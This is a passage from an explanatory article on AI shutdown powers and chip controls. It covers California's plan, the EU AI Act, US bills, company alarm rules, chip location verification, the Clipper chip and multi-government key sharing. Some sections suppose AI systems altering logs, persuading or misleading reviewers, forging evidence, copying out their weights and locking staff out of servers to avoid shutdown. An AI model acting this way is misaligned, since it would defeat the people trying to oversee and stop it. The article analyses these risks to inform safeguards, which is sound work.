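The result would depend on the testers. Rif Saurous, of the evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, CalMatters reports. Under the plan, the state would therefore license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose. The plan would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk.

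Another recommendation comes closer to a legal limit on intelligence. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says the state could limit that amount. This would restrict how quickly AI improves itself without capping how intelligent a model may be. Inspectors would struggle to distinguish automated research from human research. For example, an engineer who has an agent run 50 experiments overnight is still directing the research, but the agent is doing most of the work.

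None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it to enact "real shutdown authority". Wiblin thinks a court challenge is a bigger risk to the plan than a federal law overriding it. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges a more basic limit, which is the difficulty of disabling models already running on independent outside servers.

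### Stop buttons in Europe and Montana

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives the power to stop an AI system to the people using it, not to the government. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants or manage critical infrastructure. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, for some systems until as late as December 2027.

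The words "safe state" affect the choice between hardware and software. Cutting power to an AI system that runs a chemical plant stops the system but may leave a valve open. A safe halt may need working software to close the valves in the right order, or an ordinary controller that takes over when the AI stops.

The act gives the Commission a separate power to request that developers of the most capable general-purpose models restrict, withdraw or recall them. Like the June order in the United States, this power is aimed at products on the market, so a developer could withdraw a model from sale and keep running it internally.

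Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act requires less. Anyone who lets an AI system control a critical infrastructure facility must have a reasonable risk management policy, which could include an off-switch. The law's main purpose is to protect computing from the government, so state restrictions on lawful computing must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A shutdown order against a model that was attacking a power grid would probably pass this test, but officials would find it harder to justify an order based on suspicion.

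The rules for the most powerful models in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, lists the bill's main duties as publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and submitting to independent review. That list does not include a power to order a shutdown. As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties in several of these areas, though a version that Trahan outlined in November would let stronger state laws stand.

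A bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress, and that Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved first, since it lost two models because of a letter. Requiring a court's approval would have been a protection in June, when the facts were in dispute and the model was not acting on its own. But it would work poorly in an emergency in which a model could copy itself while lawyers prepared the case. California's version handles both situations better because the order takes effect immediately and a judge can suspend it.

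### Objections to a government switch

Lieu argues that government needs this power because AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions. ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the act, gives more practical reasons in its essay *An AI 'Kill Switch'*. An engineer who spots a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to stop it. A regulator with evidence of an emergency might have to halt several companies at once. ControlAI sees the switch more as a set of procedures than as a physical device, and wants regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months.

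An industry-wide drill lasting ten minutes a year would be worth the disruption to find out whether the shutdown procedures work, although hospitals and other critical users would need warning. Neither the federal bill nor the published accounts of California's plan mention such a drill.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, told Reason that a legal minimum could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's standard instead of competing to exceed it. This worry is fair for safety tests, since a company can design a model to pass them. It is less convincing for off-switches, because customers see little of how a company would shut down a model in an emergency, which gives companies little reason to compete on it.

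Thierer's concern about abuse is stronger. He thinks a government switch over any communications technology is extraordinarily dangerous and raises free-speech problems. Reason describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" that its supporters abandoned partly because it might threaten speech and create a single point of failure. Millions of people now use AI models to write and look things up, so an official who could switch off one company's model could use that power to punish the company for its politics.

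The June order is the best evidence for this concern. But the government issued it without the AI Kill Switch Act, under a law with fewer published conditions, and without a public explanation. Rejecting the act would leave that power in place. Anyone worried about abuse should want Congress to set conditions for every kind of shutdown order, including those issued under export law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar in the days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

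*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does name the official and list the triggers, but it is vaguer about what the order would shut off. Its phrase "shut down such technology" could mean closing a website, stopping every copy the company runs, or ending the training of a successor.

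Others warn that the switch itself would be a target, as in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). If one device could disable every leading model, a hostile government or an AI system would want control of it, and could use it to take down the AI that hospitals, banks and network defenders depend on. The federal bill avoids the worst of this because, as Anadolu Agency explains, Homeland Security would have no universal switch and no direct access to companies' servers, and each company would operate its own switch.

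An attacker could still forge an order. A company with 90 minutes to comply has little time to check whether a letter is genuine, and its staff may fear the fines for delay more than the cost of an unnecessary shutdown. Digital signatures would help, as they did when researchers tested whether models could recognise genuine stop requests, and so would a telephone number the company had checked in advance.

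The article in the Washington Examiner opens with a scenario it compares to science fiction, in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A software off-switch behind those passwords would fail, but staff could still throw a breaker by hand, so the scenario supports hardware off-switches more than it counts against off-switches in general.

### Thirty minutes to decide

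Government orders are likely to be too slow for the first hour of an emergency, so the company's own staff have to act. They may hesitate because a false alarm wastes expensive work. OpenAI now has a rule that work pauses unless someone clears the alarm within 30 minutes, so hesitation stops the work instead of letting it continue. An expiring chip licence works similarly, because the chip stops working unless the licence is renewed.

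Half an hour is still long enough for a model of Ergo's size to send out one copy of its weights over a fast, unmonitored connection. The rule also doesn't help if someone clears the alarm by mistake, as OpenAI's staff in effect did on 27 June when they let the agents' test continue after an alert.

Frequent alarms would make such mistakes more likely. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and one in a hundred sets off a false alarm. Reviewing 100 alarms for 30 minutes each takes 50 hours, more than six people can do in an eight-hour shift. Staff would soon learn to clear them quickly. Francesca Rossi, who leads AI governance at IBM, says in the company's *What a new global AI safety report means for enterprise* (2026) oversight "becomes symbolic" if people are overloaded or lack the right information.

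A capable system could also mislead the reviewers by explaining away its behaviour in a persuasive message or altering the logs they use to check it. If the reviewers ask another AI to summarise the logs, they may trust the summary too readily. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) lists this tendency, called automation bias, among the risks of relying on AI tools.

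Government officials would have the same problem, because most of their evidence would come from the company. Consulting several people does not help much if they all see the same records. If a forged log has a 30% chance of fooling any one official, it would fool all three officials in a group 2.7% of the time (0.3³) if they investigated independently, but close to 30% of the time could be possible if they all relied on that log. A system could also use forged evidence to get a harmless rival shut down, perhaps one that was helping to defend against it. Records from a device that the system can't alter, such as a separate power meter or a network tap, would help even if the off-switch was software.

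A high standard of proof protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it also favours a system that is good at hiding what it does. The federal bill partly solves this by counting concealment from a monitor as an incident in itself, so officials who found that a model had tampered with its logs could act without first proving what it had been hiding.

A law could require stronger evidence for longer shutdowns. A pause of a few hours does much less harm than a ban of several weeks, so officials can justify it when they are much less certain. If a pause does a tenth of the harm of a full shutdown and is just as likely to prevent the damage, it is worth ordering when the alarm is a tenth as likely to be genuine. The law could allow a short pause on limited evidence, but require stronger evidence and a judge's approval to extend it.

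## Remote control over chips sold abroad

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and customers in dozens of countries use them. If the chips had off-switches that worked through expiring licences, whoever held the signing keys could stop computers in another country without its consent. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models gave those customers a reason to worry about who would hold the keys.

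Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require checks that AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in prohibited countries. The bill doesn't require an off-switch, but much of the argument about it has been over off-switches.

### The Chip Security Act

According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor to import chips legally into a third country, such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

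Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May of that year. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a later version in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would allow a year and let the department accept on-site audits, a trusted company's statement that it still controls all its chips, location checks by signal, or other methods. The department could also keep a register of where exported chips are and who uses them.

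The June text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require anything that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This clause doesn't stop the secretary from requiring an off-switch under another law, and the text leaves the department's other export powers intact. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a group that campaigns for it, therefore overstates the clause when it says that the act explicitly forbids such mechanisms.

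Cotton's version had no such clause. It ordered a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* interprets that phrase as slowing the chips down or switching them off.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congressional leaders expected to release that bill within days, and both chambers still have to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill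 every year for half a century, so the act's prospects are good, though Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce* describes a possible showdown with the president over the chip measures.

If the June deadlines are kept and the act becomes law this month, the checks will be mandatory by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

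### Measuring distance with a signal

A location check by signal works in the same way as the location rule on a flexHEG. A trusted server in a known place, called a *landmark*, sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. The signal has to travel there and back at no more than the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

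Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and no signal can travel faster, so a chip that responds within one millisecond is within 150 kilometres of the sender. Light travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the signal used ordinary cables, the chip is within 100 kilometres.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, gives the example of a landmark server in Osaka that checks the location of a chip in a Tokyo data centre. A signal takes 9.33 milliseconds to reach the chip and return. Because the signal can travel no faster than light in fibre, the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. If the buyer secretly resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the round trip takes about 48.5 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka, an area that includes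 much of China, so officials have a reason to investigate.

A slow reply fails to clear a chip but doesn't prove smuggling, because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. If the check assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light, the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, which is far enough to include Shanghai, about 1,360 kilometres away. A landmark in Tokyo would rule out Shanghai. IAPS estimates that checks using the full speed of light might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where they should be.

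Delaying a chip's replies only makes it look further away. An owner can make a distant chip look somewhat closer by using a private fibre line, which avoids the detours of ordinary internet routes. Extracting the chip's secret key is a better way to cheat, because a cheap computer in Tokyo could then answer for a chip in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

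Smugglers can also keep a chip offline. The authorities would learn that it had stopped responding, but they wouldn't know where it was and couldn't stop it from working.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that location checks would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but have significant shortcomings. They are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). They also can't show who is using a chip, so Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries' data centres would pass.

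The cost is modest. IAPS first estimated it at under $1 million for several years, with a few dozen landmark servers. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each, for a total of up to $12.5 million a year, about the price of 400 H100s.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, but gave no starting date.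 The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It depends on signed reports that only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support, so it does not cover the H100s that smugglers have been selling for years.

### "No kill switches"

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the security of its H20 chip. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

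Nvidia replied in August with a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." It denied that its chips had any of these and argued that they never should. It said a switch that the owner couldn't remove would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. Nvidia compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It did not object to software that the owner chooses to turn on, such as a phone's tracking feature.

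Nvidia also has a commercial reason for this position, because foreign customers who distrust its chips may buy from a competitor. Transformer notes that compulsory tracking could make Chinese suppliers such as Huawei more attractive, though their chips were still far behind.

The security argument against a switch that obeys an order to stop is strong, because anyone who stole the signing key could shut down every chip that accepted it. With expiring licences, a thief who had the key could keep chips running but couldn't order them to stop. To shut them down, an attacker would have to block new licences until the existing ones ran out. Licences therefore give foreign customers some protection against hackers, but none against the government that issues them, which can stop renewing them.

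Customers already trust Nvidia more than its slogan suggests, because the company signs the firmware for its chips and a malicious update could disable them. But an owner can refuse to install an update and couldn't stop a licence from expiring, so an off-switch would give Nvidia a power it doesn't have now.

Timing a signal to check a chip's location can't stop the chip, so the act's supporters are right to reply that a location check is not a switch. But the check could become part of one. IAPS describes *region locking*, in which a chip stops working if it can't verify its location, much as some printers reject cartridges from another region. A foreign buyer can't be sure that a later firmware update won't add region locking, or that a later Congress won't require it.

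### The Clipper chip

In its August statement, Nvidia cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993 to encrypt telephone calls with a cipher from the National Security Agency. The government split each chip's key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to a branch of the Treasury. Investigators with legal authorisation could obtain both parts and listen to the calls.

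The Clipper chip sent a block of data with each call so that investigators could identify the key they needed. A 16-bit checksum protected the block. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random blocks until the receiving chip accepted one. With 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible checksums, this took about 42 minutes on average. The call was still encrypted, but the government could no longer identify the key. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

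The Clipper chip is a good precedent for the problem of trust. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys were held by the US government, and splitting the keys between two agencies didn't reassure them because both belonged to that government. Clipper also shows how a small design mistake can undermine a control after the chips are in production.

Clipper is weaker evidence for Nvidia's claim about hackers. Blaze's trick let users block government eavesdropping, but it didn't let criminals listen in. A spy with a stolen Clipper key could also have listened for years without anyone knowing, whereas people whose chips were switched off with a stolen key would notice at once. Finally, Clipper's customers could choose other encryption, including free software. Buyers of the most powerful AI chips have fewer alternatives, so a government could impose an off-switch on them more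 easily, at least until Chinese chips catch up.

### Sharing control between governments

Clipper divided its keys between two agencies of one government. A scheme for AI chips could divide control between several governments, so that none of them could disable chips alone. Suppose five governments take part and every licence needs three signatures:

1. Each government creates its own signing key and publishes the matching public key.
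2. The manufacturer builds the five public keys into every chip, along with the rule that a licence needs three valid signatures.
3. When a chip needs a new licence, its owner sends the chip's nonce to all five governments.
4. Each government decides for itself whether to sign.
5. The chip checks the signatures and keeps running if at least three are genuine.

If the United States refused to sign, any three of the other four could keep the chip running. A government that wanted to license a forbidden training run would need two others to agree.

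The governments could instead divide a single key into five shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. Someone picks a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as:

y = 7 + 3x + 2x²

Each government gets one point on the curve. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the heights are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Any three points are enough to work out the curve and find the 7, which is the height where it crosses the vertical axis. Two points are not enough, because curves of this type can pass through both and cross the axis at any height. Real systems use enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. The governments can produce a joint signature without putting the key together, and the chip then has to check only that one signature, which suits a design with thousands of small circuits.

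Either version can end in *deadlock*. If three of the five governments refuse to sign, or lose their keys, the chips stop even though nothing is wrong with them. The opposite failure is *collusion*, in which three governments license something the agreement forbids. Requiring more signatures makes collusion harder but deadlock easier. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign, and a 10% chance of misusing its key or letting someone steal it, all independently of the others:

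| Signatures required | Chance of deadlock | Chance of an improper licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Requiring signatures from three of the five governments is a flawed compromise, because governments don't act independently. If three of them are allies, they can license whatever they like and refuse licences to the other two. The agreement could require at least one signature from each side, but each side would then have a veto, and could stop its rival's chips by refusing to sign new licences when the old ones expire.

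The governments could avoid this by letting chips run unless three of them sign an order to stop. No single government could then disable anyone's chips. But an owner could block the order from reaching the chips, as smugglers could with any chip that runs until it receives a stop signal.

A better compromise is to let chips without a licence keep running approved models or working in small clusters, as Petrie and colleagues suggest for flexHEGs. If the governments deadlocked, large training runs would stop but hospitals could keep using their software, so a veto would be less dangerous. The governments would also have to share control of firmware updates, because an update could change the rule about signatures. Urgent security repairs would therefore need three signatures too.

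### Devices under a treaty

A treaty that capped AI training, like the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require the United States and China to trust the same devices. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that it would reject a switch that Washington controlled. That reaction is weaker evidence of how China would respond to a switch under joint control, which nobody has offered.

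China would need to check that American-designed chips had no hidden switch. Its inspectors would have to see the full design, take apart a sample of finished chips to confirm that they matched it, and examine the firmware and how it is updated. American companies would be reluctant to show a competitor their most valuable designs. A separate, simpler guarantee processor with a published design would reduce the problem, but inspectors would still have to check that no data could bypass it.

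The United States would worry more about chips that China had not declared. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from Taiwan's TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Inspectors would therefore need production records from chip factories, including China's own, as well as access to declared data centres. They would also have to visit at short notice. Rehman points out that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act could give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive, and that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits to prevent the same kind of evasion.

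Rehman also thinks the act's register of exported chips could later help to verify a treaty, and wants Congress to make it compulsory. The register would be a useful start for chips abroad, but the act exempts chips inside the United States. A treaty would have to cover those too, because China would want to know what American laboratories were training.

Rivals would find location checks harder to trust. Landmarks work best when they are close to the chips, so some would have to be in China, where the government could tamper with them. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a machine's apparent location by about 700 kilometres. CSET recommends that an independent organisation run the landmarks for American export controls. Under a treaty, inspectors from both sides would probably have to guard them.

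Both governments would accept monitoring more readily than a switch that the other side could use. A network tap or a power meter can reveal a forbidden training run, but it can't shut down a country's computers during a war. Each government could keep the off-switches for its own data centres and let foreign inspectors watch it test them. That might be enough to deal with a runaway system, since both governments would want to stop it. It wouldn't stop a government from deliberately breaking the cap, because that government would leave its own chips on. Other governments would have to detect the violation and decide how to respond.
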